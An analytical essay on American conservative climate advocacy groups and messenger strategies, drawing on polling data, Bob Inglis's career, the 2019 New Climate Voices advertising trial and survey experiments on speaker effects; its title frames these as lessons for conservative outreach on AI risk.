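# Conservative climate advocacy groups and what they show about recruiting conservative voices on AI risk

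## Messenger strategies and the record of Republican opinion on climate

Conservative climate advocacy groups are American organisations in which Republicans, libertarians and others on the right argue for action on climate change, mainly to fellow conservatives. Many call themselves the "eco-right". The best known are republicEn, the Climate Leadership Council and the American Conservation Coalition, and Republican members of Congress have also formed climate caucuses. Their policies differ considerably, but they all try to change a group's position by choosing who speaks to it, usually someone it already trusts. This is called a messenger strategy. Conservative groups that warn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too, and there are more than ten years of results from the climate groups to judge it by.

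### Why the speaker should matter

Few voters can check a climate model, so most judge a climate claim partly by who makes it. When a Democratic politician or an environmental activist warns about warming, many Republicans suspect the speaker wanted more regulation anyway. A conservative who gives the same warning should escape that suspicion.

Polling gives this reasoning some support, because Republicans do not seem to be short of information. *Climate-Change Views*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap's 2008 analysis for the polling company Gallup, reported that the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring rose from 39% in 1997 to 56% in 2008. Meanwhile, the share who thought its effects had already begun fell from 47% to 41%. Education also makes little difference among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change*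 (2026) found that about one in five Republicans at every level of education blame warming mainly on people. Among Democrats, the share rises from 63% of those who went no further than high school to nine in ten of those with a postgraduate degree. None of this proves that a different speaker would do better, but it suggests that giving Republicans more facts will do little to change their views.

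The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, traces the strategy to social identity theory, which holds that people place themselves in groups (rural, evangelical, conservative) based on shared beliefs. In its example, a strong supporter of the armed forces would probably listen more readily to an Air Force general on climate than to a newly enlisted airman. The example mixes group membership with status, since the airman belongs to the military as much as the general does and lacks only the rank. Messenger strategies usually rely on both, so it helps to name them separately.

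An *in-group messenger* is a speaker whom the audience sees as one of its own because they share a party, faith, profession or ideology. For example, a dairy farmer who threw away the county's leaflet about a new cattle feed may try the feed after a neighboring farmer says it worked.

An *elite cue* is a signal from a party leader, politician or media figure that tells supporters what people like them think. For example, a voter who has never heard of a water bond on her ballot may vote against it because she remembers that the governor she supports opposes it, without learning anything about water. Cues can also undo agreement. The psychologists Rode and Ditto note in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, a review of experiments, that conservatives and liberals alike at first supported the Green New Deal, a Democratic package of climate policies. Conservatives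 then turned against it, especially those who followed conservative media.

A *costly signal* is a statement that people believe more readily because it could harm the person who makes it. Customers trust a car salesman who recommends the cheaper model because he loses commission by doing so. Similarly, a Republican congressman who endorses a carbon tax risks a primary challenge, so it is hard to attribute his position to ambition. But if his voters decide that he is no longer one of them, he loses his standing as an in-group messenger, even though he has shown that he is sincere.

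Campaigners have used these ideas in advertising. The videos in a 2019 field trial were based partly on social identity theory and elite cues, according to Scimex's press notice *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*. It is less certain that Republican endorsements reliably persuade Republicans. Rode and Ditto found that Republican endorsements of a specific policy often helped, but some general climate messages from Republican speakers had no effect or raised scepticism.

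### Four outcomes

Campaigners and journalists often speak of "moving Republicans on climate" as if that were a single thing. It can mean a change in any of four:

- *belief*, what voters think is true about warming and its causes;
- *salience*, how much weight they give the issue compared with others;
- *policy support*, which measures they would accept;
- *legislators' votes*, what members of Congress do when a bill reaches the floor.

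A hypothetical district shows how belief in warming can rise sharply with little effect on voters' priorities, their support for policy or their representative's vote. Of the 100 people who vote in its Republican primary, 30 think warming is under way. After a retired general tours the district, 45 do, a bigger gain than most campaigns could hope for. But the number who say climate will decide their vote rises only from two to three, and support for a carbon tax only from 20 to 22, because most of the newly convinced dislike taxes as much as before. Another 25 would back a challenger against any incumbent who voted for the tax. The congresswoman would risk losing those 25 to please three, so she votes no, as she did the year before.

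The researchers who ran the 2019 trial allowed for at least part of this, writing that shifting basic beliefs "does not always lead to changes in behaviors or policy support" (quoted in The Journalist's Resource).

Change does not have to start with voters either. Dunlap describes a modest gap between the parties in pro-environmental voting in Congress from 1970 onward. It became noticeable after Republicans took the House in 1994, and by 2008 he called it "a chasm". Among the public, Democrats' support for more environmental spending was typically only about 10 points above Republicans' until the mid-1990s, and that gap began to widen late in the decade. Legislators divided before the public did, so a strategy of trying to persuade voters in the hope that legislators will follow depends on the opposite order.

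### Belief from 1997 to 2026

Gallup has the longest usable series. Since 1997 it has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin to happen, with answers that range from "they have already begun to happen" to "they will never happen". Climate Advocacy Lab (2026), a resource site for climate campaigners, gives the full wording. Dunlap gives the party figures for 1997 and 2008, and Gallup's *Conservatives' Doubts About Global Warming Grow* (2010) gives those for the low point that followed. Gallup (2018) covers 2017 and 2018, and Gallup (2021) adds a later reading. The newest figures, from March 2026, are in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

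| Year | Republicans who say effects have already begun | Democrats who say so | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| 2010 | 31% | 66% | 35 |
| 2017 | 41% | 73% | 32 |
| 2018 | 34% | 82% | 48 |
| 2021 | 29% | 82% | 53 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

The figure for the whole country hides nearly all of this. It was 61% in 2008 and 61% again in 2026.

In 1997 the parties barely differed on Gallup's question. By 2008 the gap was 35 points, about two-thirds of its present size, mostly because Democrats had risen 30 points while Republicans had slipped six. Both parties then fell ten points in two years. Axios (2018) cites Anthony Leiserowitz, director of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, as finding that Republican belief that climate change is happening peaked during John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign and had dropped 14% by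 2010. Leiserowitz called McCain, a Republican senator who had proposed limits on carbon emissions, a "climate champion". Republicans seem to have responded to an elite cue that was later withdrawn, but Democrats, who had no reason to take their cues from McCain, fell just as far on Gallup's question, so something broader must also have contributed.

The Republican figure was back at 41% in 2017 and has drifted down since. Changes from one year to the next deserve little weight. Gallup interviewed 1,041 adults in 2018, of whom perhaps 300 were Republicans, and the margin of error for a group that size is six points or more. The fall from 41% to 34% in one year could be partly noise, and the difference between 31% in 2010 and 28% in 2026 is well within the margin of error. The fall from 47% to 28% over the whole period is too large to be noise, but it doesn't show that a fifth of Republicans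 changed their minds, because Gallup interviews different people each year and the party's membership has changed too. If Republicans who worried about the climate began to call themselves independents, the Republican figure would drop without anyone changing their mind.

Gallup asks people whether global warming is caused by pollution from human activities or by natural changes in the environment. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats chose human activities. The Republican share fell to 42% in 2008, 40% in 2017, 32% in 2021 and 28% in 2026, when the Democratic share was 90%. Pew Research Center also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are unsure. In its 2026 survey, 21% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said human activity was the cause. Pew's Republican figure has not changed since 2016, while Gallup's has fallen over the past decade.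 Some of the difference may arise because Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Gallup reports independents separately.

The most favorable evidence for the eco-right comes from joint Yale and George Mason University surveys that ask whether global warming is happening. In the April 2020 wave, according to *A new poll on climate change and political views*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of climate science, 69% of liberal and moderate Republicans and 47% of conservative Republicans said yes. An earlier NCSE summary with the same title gave 63% and 37% for a previous wave. The ten-point rise among conservative Republicans is a real change, though some of it was recovery from a decline that began with the 2016 election. The trend also depends on the question asked, since Gallup's figure for Republicans who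 thought the effects of global warming had begun fell over roughly the same years.

Age divides Republicans more than education does. About four in ten Republicans under 30 told Pew in 2026 that human activity is the main cause of climate change, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. One survey cannot show whether younger Republicans will keep that view as they age.

### Salience and policy support

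Climate change was a very low priority for Republicans before most of these groups existed, and it still is. Pew's yearly list of priorities for the president and Congress is the longest record. In Pew Research Center (2010), 11% of Republicans called global warming a "top priority", against 43% of Democrats. The figures were 15% and 62% in Pew Research Center's *Poll* (2017), and 12% and 59% in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Top Policy Priority for 2024* (2024). Pew changed the wording from "global warming" to "global climate change" in 2015, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the Republican figure barely moved.

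Gallup's question about worry shows a similar or worse trend. The share of Republicans who worried "a great deal" about global warming fell from 18% in Gallup (2017) to 6% in March 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Democrats' worry has risen and fallen with events in Washington. According to Gallup (2023), the share was 66% in 2017, after Donald Trump took office, 78% in 2020 and 65% in 2023.

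Many Republican voters support some climate policies, but few say the issue will be very important to their vote. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 survey of registered voters, found that 76% of liberal and moderate Republicans and 45% of conservative Republicans supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Only 8% of all Republicans in the same survey said global warming would be "very important" to their vote for Congress in 2026, against 61% of Democrats. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 54% of Republicans favoured taking part in international efforts on climate, while 31% thought the federal government was doing too little.

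Poll answers like these can reflect weakly held opinions. Leiserowitz and colleagues also asked about the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, a Republican proposal to charge imports according to the carbon pollution from making them. Only 2% of voters had heard even a moderate amount about it, but 78% supported it after reading a short description. They gave that support before hearing from any opponents, so a senator would be unwise to treat these voters as a constituency for the bill.

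Republican support for renewable energy can also fall sharply while belief in human-caused climate change holds steady. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that most Republicans now want the country to prioritize fossil fuels over wind and solar power, the reverse of their view in 2020. Independent Women's *Poll* (2026), a post by a conservative advocacy group, cites Pew figures showing that the share of Republicans who put wind and solar first fell from 65% to 28% in six years, while the share of Democrats who did fell from 91% to 83%. Pew conducted its interviews a few weeks into the American military conflict with Iran, when energy markets were in turmoil, which may have made the answers more pronounced. But Pew describes the decline as part of a continuing trend, and its figure for Republican belief in a human cause hardly changed over the same six years.

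These surveys give a Republican legislator little reason to risk supporting climate action. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 37% of conservative Republicans would rather vote for a candidate who opposes action on global warming, while 21% would prefer one who supports it. About a third will vote only for a candidate who wants to increase the use of fossil fuels. Among liberal and moderate Republicans, 42% prefer a candidate who supports action, but for 81% a candidate's position on renewable energy would not decide their vote.

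### The groups arrived after the split

republicEn began in 2012, the Climate Leadership Council and the American Conservation Coalition in 2017, and the House's Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021. By 2008 the gap on Gallup's question already stood at 35 points. None of these organisations can have caused that division, and none had the chance to prevent it. They set out to persuade people who had already taken sides, which is harder than reaching them before the sides form.

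The years since their founding are a fairer test, but national polls are too imprecise to measure small effects. If some 70 million American adults call themselves Republicans, a group that converted 100,000 of them would raise the Republican figure by about a seventh of a percentage point, far too little for Gallup or Pew to detect. The polls can rule out a large shift in Republican opinion on the causes of warming or on its importance, but not the possibility that the groups persuaded many people or that Republican belief would have fallen further without them. Testing those possibilities requires comparing Republicans who heard the messenger with similar Republicans who did not.

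## republicEn and the field trial of conservative climate advertising

In the summer of 2019, researchers showed some residents of the St. Louis and Atlanta suburbs a month of online videos in which conservatives talked about climate change, and compared them with residents who were not shown the videos. One of the speakers was Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina and the founder of republicEn, the oldest of the main eco-right groups. Inglis tells audiences how he changed his mind on climate. His admirers tend to add that this cost him his seat, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that he changed his mind.

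### From dismissal to a carbon tax

Inglis first sat in the House from 1993 to 1999. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he recalls that all he knew about climate change then was that Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, wanted action on it, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me". He kept a promise to leave after three terms, lost a Senate race, and in 2004 prepared to run for his old seat. His son, who had just turned 18, said he would vote for him but told him to "clean up your act on the environment". Inglis's wife and four daughters agreed. Back in Congress, he travelled with the House Science Committee to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef, trips he credits with overturning his views. If he remembers correctly, his family made him willing to look at the evidence before he had seen any. republicEn hopes a fellow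 conservative can do the same for other Republicans.

In December 2008 Inglis and Arthur Laffer, an economist whom conservatives admire for his case for tax cuts, argued for a carbon tax in the New York Times. In 2009 Inglis introduced the Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act. After his defeat, he explained the idea in an interview with Mother Jones, *Confessions of a Tea Party Casualty*. The government would tax carbon dioxide emissions, mainly from coal and gas plants, and cut payroll taxes by the same amount, so its total revenue would not rise. A border carbon adjustment would take the tax off exports and charge it on imports. If the tax were $20 a ton and making a ton of steel released two tons of carbon dioxide, an American mill would pay $40 on each ton of steel it sold at home and nothing on steel it sold abroad. A Chinese mill would also pay $40 on each ton it sold in the United States, so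 the tax would give Chinese steel no advantage in either market.

Inglis voted against the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. He thought it was "hopelessly complicated" and expected it to help manufacturers in China and India. Republican leaders in the House took no interest in his alternative. "It's the t-word," he told Mother Jones, referring to the fact that it was a tax.

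### How much climate had to do with the 2010 defeat

Four challengers ran against Inglis in the Republican primary of June 2010. Trey Gowdy, the chief prosecutor for the Spartanburg area, won 39% of the vote to Inglis's 27%, then won the runoff two weeks later by 71% to 29%. The John F. Kennedy Library Foundation later gave Inglis its Profile in Courage Award for reversing his position on climate. Mason 4C's *republicEn*, a page from George Mason University's climate communication center, reproduces the citation. The citation says that Inglis called for action knowing it might hurt his career, and the next sentence says he lost. Readers will naturally infer that he lost because he called for action.

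Reporters who covered the race gave climate a smaller part. In March, Roll Call's *S.C. Lawmaker Faces Crowded GOP Primary* (2010) listed his support for cutting carbon emissions among the positions that irked hard-core conservatives. Roll Call's *The Inglis Patient's Diagnosis* (2010), published between the primary and the runoff, did not mention climate. It cited his vote for the 2008 bank bailout and his vote against sending more troops to Iraq. It also noted that he had told a town hall meeting to turn off the Fox News host Glenn Beck, and had called on a fellow South Carolina Republican to apologise for shouting "You lie!" at President Obama. Fox News' *S.C. Congressman Bob Inglis Ousted in GOP Runoff* cited the bailout and the remark about Beck. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010), published on the night of the defeat, mentioned his environmental work, but only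 as something that had "occasionally angered conservatives".

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*, Inglis's 2008 primary challenger thought him vulnerable because of his moderate views on the environment and the Iraq war. Two-thirds of Republican primary voters backed Inglis anyway. He then voted for the bailout, Obama took office, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against government spending and the new president, turned on Republicans it thought too accommodating. Inglis also faced stronger opponents in 2010. Gowdy expected to have nearly $400,000 by the end of March that year, while the 2008 challenger had raised less than $30,000. Inglis introduced his carbon tax between the two primaries, so it may have contributed to his defeat, but the 2008 result suggests that a reputation for caring about the environment was not enough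 to beat him.

Voting for the bailout was dangerous for other Republicans that year too. Gresham Barrett, a South Carolina congressman who had also supported it, had once been the front-runner for governor. The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, ‘Bailout Bob’ Inglis* reported approvingly that Barrett lost his runoff by 65% to 35% the same day Inglis lost his.

Inglis lost by so much that climate alone could have cost him the nomination only if about three in ten of Gowdy's runoff voters preferred Inglis on everything else. Nothing in the coverage suggests a bloc that large. More likely, many voters had already concluded from the bailout, Iraq and Beck that Inglis was no longer a loyal Republican, and the carbon tax confirmed that view. He had nonetheless voted with his party 95% of the time in 2009. In the Washington Examiner's *S.C. conservatives put Rep. Inglis out of work* (2010), Inglis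 said that since returning to Congress he had not been "a very good match with the partisans". When Mother Jones asked why conservatives had demonised climate change, he said that if he knew, he might not have lost.

His story is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than of what would happen to another Republican. Too many other things went wrong for him at once for his defeat to show how many votes a Republican would lose by supporting a carbon tax.

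### republicEn's method and reach

Inglis launched the Energy and Enterprise Initiative at George Mason University in 2012, and the initiative runs republicEn as its public campaign. republicEn promotes an end to energy subsidies and a carbon tax that includes a charge at the border. The revenue would be returned through cuts to other taxes. Inglis told The Christian Science Monitor that the aim was to speak "the language of conservatism" to conservatives. He spends much of his time driving to meetings, and local volunteers and organisers, whom the group calls outreach liaisons, set up many of the talks. A small staff produces webinars for a national list of supporters and a podcast, *EcoRight Speaks*, which reached its thirteenth season in 2026. Donors help to pay for this work.

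In a September 2026 newsletter, Inglis and his staff expected to reach 100 events for the year by the end of that month, which would put republicEn on course for its busiest year. Many of the audiences were not especially Republican. Of 18 events the newsletter listed between August 2026 and the following April, six were for Republican clubs and student groups, and six were university classes or campus talks. The rest included three Rotary clubs, an environmental law group's gathering and a conference in Ireland.

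These are small numbers for a national campaign. A symposium at Coastal Carolina University, one of the year's highlights, drew 150 people. If all 100 events had drawn that many, and every listener had been a Republican, Inglis and his colleagues would have reached 15,000 people, or about one in every 4,700 Republican adults in the country. Talks on that scale could matter only if the people who attend influence others. republicEn seems to assume they do, since the same newsletter lists the mayors, state senators and party chairs whom Inglis met that month.

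In a January 2026 letter to republicEn's supporters, Inglis argued that politicians follow rather than lead, so pressure on Congress has to come from conservatives in members' districts. In the 1990s, however, Congress divided on the environment before the public did, which gives some reason to doubt this. Inglis acknowledged that in the previous year Congress had eliminated clean energy incentives, President Trump had called climate change a "hoax" at the United Nations, and Republicans in Congress who cared about the issue had been "silent". He saw hope in members who were defending offshore wind or an electric vehicle plant in their own districts. But those members had local jobs to protect, and might have done the same even if no one had ever spoken to them about the climate.

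In August 2026 Inglis spoke to the First Tuesday Club in Columbia, South Carolina, a group of active Republicans that included campaign operatives. He told them the story of his conversion on climate and then spoke about China moving ahead of the United States in electrification, which he compared to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. When he asked which he should lead with, they called out "China!", and he has opened his talks with China ever since.

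The new opening may well get a warmer hearing, but a show of voices in one room is evidence of what an audience enjoys, not of what changes its mind. The new opening also changes what he is asking people to accept. A Republican can want America to beat China at making batteries while still believing that warming is natural. If the new talk works, it may raise support for some energy policies without changing what people believe about warming, and the argument about China doesn't lead directly to a carbon tax.

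### The charge that it is conservative in name only

Gowdy and the other challengers portrayed Inglis as a liberal in 2010, and he has since given such critics more evidence. He signed a public letter condemning Trump in 2016 and endorsed Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in 2024. A suspicious Republican could also point to the funding for the research on New Climate Voices, the video campaign in which Inglis appeared. Scimex lists the funders as the public relations firm Fenton Communications, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, none of which is a conservative institution. Such a Republican could see republicEn as part of the environmental movement, with a Republican as its spokesman.

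Inglis answers with his record and his policy. The American Conservative Union, which scores members of Congress on their votes, gave him a lifetime rating of 93%, and gun-rights and anti-abortion groups also supported him. He bases his case for taxing carbon on property rights. He told Mother Jones that "you cannot do on your property what harms your neighbor's property", which he called biblical law. A carbon tax that replaces other taxes need not enlarge the government, and he would abolish subsidies that many Democrats want to keep.

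That is a good answer to the claim that his economics are left-wing, but it is unlikely to make him an in-group messenger for voters who judge conservatism by loyalty to Trump. Republican clubs still invite him, and the First Tuesday Club raised no objection when he told its members that talk of a climate "hoax" was going out of fashion. But clubs that find him unacceptable presumably do not invite him, so his reception at the clubs he visits is a poor guide to how most Republicans would see him.

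### The New Climate Voices trial

Advertising reaches people who would never come to a talk, and randomly choosing where it runs allows a fair test. Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson, Seth Rosenthal and Anthony Leiserowitz reported such a test in *Nature Climate Change* in June 2021. Earlier experiments had mostly shown messages to people who were paid to focus on them. Goldberg's team wanted to know whether the messages would still work in a busy Facebook feed.

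The team chose two closely contested congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. Goldberg told The Journalist's Resource that people in politically mixed groups are easier to persuade because they are more used to having their views challenged. The researchers randomly chose which zip codes in the districts would receive the adverts. The advertising company Centro, since renamed Basis, then used voter records and statistical models to pick out likely viewers. Etter-Krause (2021) explains in *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism*, on the company's website, that Centro looked for moderate sceptics and avoided both believers and firm deniers. The adverts ran from July 19 to August 20, 2019 on Facebook, on YouTube and in banners across the web. People in the chosen zip codes received an average of about seven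 videos each.

There were four speakers, and Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate* describes six of their videos:

- Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, made three. In one she explained why her faith leads her to care about the climate, and in the others she went through the science.
- Inglis told the story of how he had changed his mind.
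- Jerry Taylor, the president of the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank, described how he had once thought climate change a liberal hoax.
- Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, spoke about national security and military bases at risk from rising seas.

The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 after it, through automated calls to landlines, text messages and an online panel. The second group included 540 Republicans, 418 Democrats and 502 independents, and half of the group lived in zip codes that had received the adverts. The Journalist's Resource gives the Republicans' answers to three of the questions. The last two columns of the table show ranges calculated from those answers, and the assumptions follow the table.

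| Republicans who said that global warming | With adverts | Without | Difference in points | 95% range, simple | 95% range, allowing for zip codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is real | 40% | 33% | +7 | −1 to +15 | −3 to +17 |
| is caused by humans | 29% | 19% | +10 | +3 to +17 | +1 to +19 |
| will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | +16 | +8 to +24 | +7 to +25 |

### How much of the difference could be chance

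With about 270 Republicans in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/270 + p₂(1 − p₂)/270 )

For harm to future generations, the difference between 41% and 25% is 16 points, with a margin of error of 7.8 points. The true difference is probably between 8 and 24 points, a wide range but well above zero. For the belief that warming is real, the difference between 40% and 33% is seven points, which is smaller than the margin of error of 8.1 points, so on this calculation the campaign's most basic result could be due to chance.

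That formula treats each person as a separate random draw, but the researchers assigned whole zip codes. People in the same zip code tend to have similar incomes, church attendance and local news sources. If an unusually sceptical town is assigned by chance to the group without adverts, all its residents lower that group's results. Ten people from one town therefore give the researchers less information than ten people from ten towns.

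Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents in each zip code and ρ measures how alike they are. If the 540 Republicans came from 54 zip codes, ten from each, and ρ was 0.05, the variance would rise by 45% and the margins of error by about a fifth. The last column of the table uses these assumptions. The ranges would be wider if there were fewer zip codes or if respondents within each were more alike. Adjusting for age, party and other traits could narrow them. The two groups were broadly similar in age, sex and political leaning.

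Still, the campaign as a whole probably had some effect. Etter-Krause also reports that, among Republicans, the issue's perceived importance rose 11 points, worry rose 13 and the expectation of personal harm rose 12. Each increase is larger than the margin of error, even with the same allowance for zip codes. All six results are in the same direction, but they are not independent confirmations because the same people answered all the questions.

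### Worry, policy and the part played by the speakers

The journal's press release omits the result on worry, while Grist reported that Republicans who had seen the videos were 13 points more worried than before. But the two surveys questioned different people, so the trial did not track any individual's worry from July to August. To measure the rise in importance, the researchers counted anyone who called global warming at least "somewhat" important. The trial may have made climate slightly more salient, but the question was not designed to show how it ranked against taxes or immigration.

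None of the six results concerns support for a policy. Grist described worry as one of the strongest signs that people will support climate policies, so an effect on policy support is plausible but untested.

The trial also cannot show how much the speakers mattered, because the researchers compared people who got the videos with people who got nothing. To isolate the speakers' effect, they would have needed a third set of zip codes where, say, a Democratic senator or an anonymous narrator presented the same facts. Hayhoe spent two of the six videos explaining the science, and many viewers might have learned as much from any clear speaker. The campaign wasn't designed for Democrats, but they were also more likely to accept that climate change has a human cause if they lived where the adverts ran, by 85% to 76%. Survey experiments are better at separating the speaker from the message, because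 researchers can vary one and hold the other fixed.

The team also did not measure votes or follow people for long enough to learn whether the effect lasted. In Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*, Goldberg said that lasting persuasion is hard to achieve with adverts people scroll past. The researchers warned that the results might not carry over to heavily Republican districts, which elect many of the legislators the eco-right needs.

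### A reanalysis and a later test

Three months after publication, Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute reanalysed the data in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021). They reproduced the seven-point rise among Republicans, then looked at other traits. Among white respondents of all parties, belief that warming is happening was 0.8 points lower where the adverts ran, a difference well within the standard error of 2.7 points. Among Black respondents it was 22 points higher. Most Republicans are white, so either the Republican rise came disproportionately from non-white Republicans, or belief fell among white people outside the party. The regression does not separate these two explanations.

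Harinen and colleagues also concluded, on weaker evidence, that the adverts backfired among white, middle-aged people. Belief was about six points lower with the adverts among people aged 45 to 54 and eight points lower among those aged 55 to 64, but the standard errors imply that either difference could be due to chance. They also describe no correction for the zip codes, and making one would leave the estimates even less certain.

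Their machine-learning results are more dramatic. They report a fall of 45 points among the tenth of people the model predicted would react worst, and a rise of 64 among the tenth it predicted would react best. However, they built each test by drawing 1,600 respondents at random, with repeats, and only then splitting them into a set for training the model and a set for checking it. On average, more than half of the people in the checking set would also have been in the training set, so the model was partly predicting answers it had been trained on. Reactions may have varied, but the reported size of the variation is not credible.

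Other field experiments also give reason to suspect that the original effects are too large. According to Climate Advocacy Lab, studies have found that climate messages change an average of one mind for every 43 people who see them, or a little over two points. The New Climate Voices differences are three to seven times that. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a paper on a different experiment, cites research in which some 140 mostly co-partisan adverts on Facebook or Instagram made a negligible difference to political attitudes during the 2020 campaign. Views on climate may be easier to change than views on presidential candidates, and Centro had picked its viewers for being persuadable. But a small trial can detect only large effects, and the effects it detects are often inflated by luck. To detect a two-point change reliably, Goldberg's team would have needed around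 6,500 Republicans in each group, and more after allowing for the zip codes.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial. The closest later test is Carnes and Henderson (2025), *Not Getting the Message on Climate*, which analysed a large postcard mailing by an established non-profit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change. The postcards carried messages based on earlier survey experiments, but they did not change key climate attitudes. Identical postcards did shift attitudes in a survey, but only among people who had to pay attention to them. In another real campaign, postcards with scratch-off panels to catch the eye did no better than plain ones. Seven videos may hold attention better than one postcard. Another trial with more zip codes, and a follow-up survey some months later, could settle whether they do.

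## Survey experiments on who delivers the climate message

The field trial around St. Louis and Atlanta could not separate the effect of the conservative speakers from that of their message. Survey experiments can, because researchers keep the message the same and randomly assign which speaker it is attributed to. One participant reads an argument attributed to a Republican senator, and another reads the same words attributed to a Democrat or a scientist. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if their answers to the same questions differ by more than chance would explain, the speaker must be the reason.

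A speaker's measured effect depends on the comparison group. Suppose 34% of Republicans who read nothing support a policy, compared with 40% of those who read a Republican's argument for it and 30% of those who read the same argument from a Democrat. The Republican does ten points better than the Democrat but raises support by only six. The other four points come from the Democrat lowering support, so a campaign that never planned to use the Democrat would not gain them.

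Researchers also need Democrats in the sample if they want to know whether a shared identity does the persuading. A Republican speaker who raises support by six points in both parties may simply be believable. The effect of matching the speaker to the audience is

(gain from a conservative speaker among Republicans) − (gain from the same speaker among Democrats)

with each gain taken relative to a neutral speaker. This figure carries the sampling error of four groups instead of two, so it takes a larger sample to pin down.

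### Early results in favour of Republican speakers

The first results encouraged the eco-right. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) showed people corrections of false claims about climate science, varied the corrector's party, and found that corrections from Republicans worked best. That fits the idea of a costly signal, since a Republican who defends climate science has little to gain within the party. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) then gave 1,850 people a climate message from one of four sources. Carpenter and Cruz (2026) cite that experiment in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning* as evidence that sceptical conservatives accept climate policies more readily when the source is conservative.

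A group can also act as its own messenger. Pompeo and Serdarevic (2021) note in *Is information enough?* that members of both parties underestimate how many people in their own party believe climate change is happening, Republicans more so than Democrats. They told some of the 2,319 Republicans in their study what fellow Republicans believe. This gave participants both a new fact and a cue from people like them, so the method cannot isolate the effect of the messenger.

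Even in these years the record was mixed, as Rode and Ditto's review had already shown.

### A conservative case for a meat tax

Carpenter and Cruz wanted to repeat their 2021 experiment. They theorize that people reject unwelcome arguments to protect their self-image, so an argument from someone in their own group should feel less like an attack. They picked a policy that conservatives were likely to dislike, a 10% federal tax on meat to cut emissions from livestock.

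In the first of two studies, in November 2021, people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to try to convince friends and family that the country should adopt a meat tax. About two weeks later, 651 of them read a case for the tax from an organisation with conservative, liberal or bipartisan values, and answered again. Only the organisation's name and stated values differed. The average answer rose from 2.3 to 2.8. Republicans did not respond significantly more to the conservative organisation, nor Democrats to the liberal one. The standardised coefficient for matching a conservative source to a Republican reader was 0.08, which chance could explain.

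The second study used stronger cues about the speaker and a less demanding outcome. Carpenter and Cruz asked 417 Democrats and 438 Republicans for their opinion of the tax, such as whether it was wise or foolish, good or bad, rather than whether they would campaign for it. The speaker was a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the chief executive of an agriculture company. The arguments were nearly identical, but the researchers adjusted the language to suit each speaker, so this study does not separate the effect of the speaker from that of the wording as cleanly as the first.

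Again, the conservative speaker had no particular influence on Republicans, with a coefficient of almost exactly zero. The liberal professor shifted strong Democrats more than the other speakers did and strong Republicans less, with a coefficient of 0.10. That effect is small, and the whole model explained only 2% of the variation in attitude change. On this evidence, a campaign aimed at Republicans gains more from dropping a liberal spokesman than from hiring a conservative one.

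That conclusion is weaker because, as Carpenter and Cruz acknowledge, people may see an agriculture executive as somewhat conservative. If Republicans saw him as one of their own, the study compared two in-group messengers and found them equally good, which would be little evidence of whether either is more effective than a neutral speaker.

The before-and-after scores also don't show how persuasive the message was overall. Attitude scores on the meat tax rose by 1.15 points on average, but scores on animal testing, which the researchers included as a distantly related topic, rose by 1.37. An argument about meat and the climate is unlikely to have caused the rise on animal testing, so something else probably raised the scores in the second survey. This should have affected all three groups equally, so the comparison between speakers is still valid.

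Carpenter and Cruz put more weight on "oneness", a measure of how readily people would call themselves and the speaker "we". People who felt closer to the speaker changed their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.36. But the researchers measured closeness after people had read the message, and liking the argument might well have made readers feel closer to the speaker. The paper is also inconsistent on whether Republicans felt closer to the radio host than Democrats did. According to the text they did not, but the regression coefficients imply that they did. Either way, average closeness to the speakers was only 2.7 out of 7.

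The sample was too small to catch a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two speakers, researchers need about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each group. The second study had about 146 Republicans per speaker, enough to detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation. A difference of a tenth would take nearly 1,600 per speaker. So the study makes a large advantage for the conservative host unlikely but leaves room for a small one.

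The meat tax was also a hard test because it threatens something many Republicans enjoy. Carpenter and Cruz suggest that a conservative might be more persuasive with a milder proposal. But Republican groups that ask for a carbon tax face a similar difficulty, because much of their audience dislikes that policy.

In the first study, Republicans whose politics mattered less to their sense of self did respond better to the conservative organisation, while the most committed barely responded to any messenger. Carpenter and Cruz had predicted the opposite, and the pattern did not recur for the meat tax in the second study, so a campaign should not use it to choose whom to target.

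### Biden, Portman and the bipartisan message

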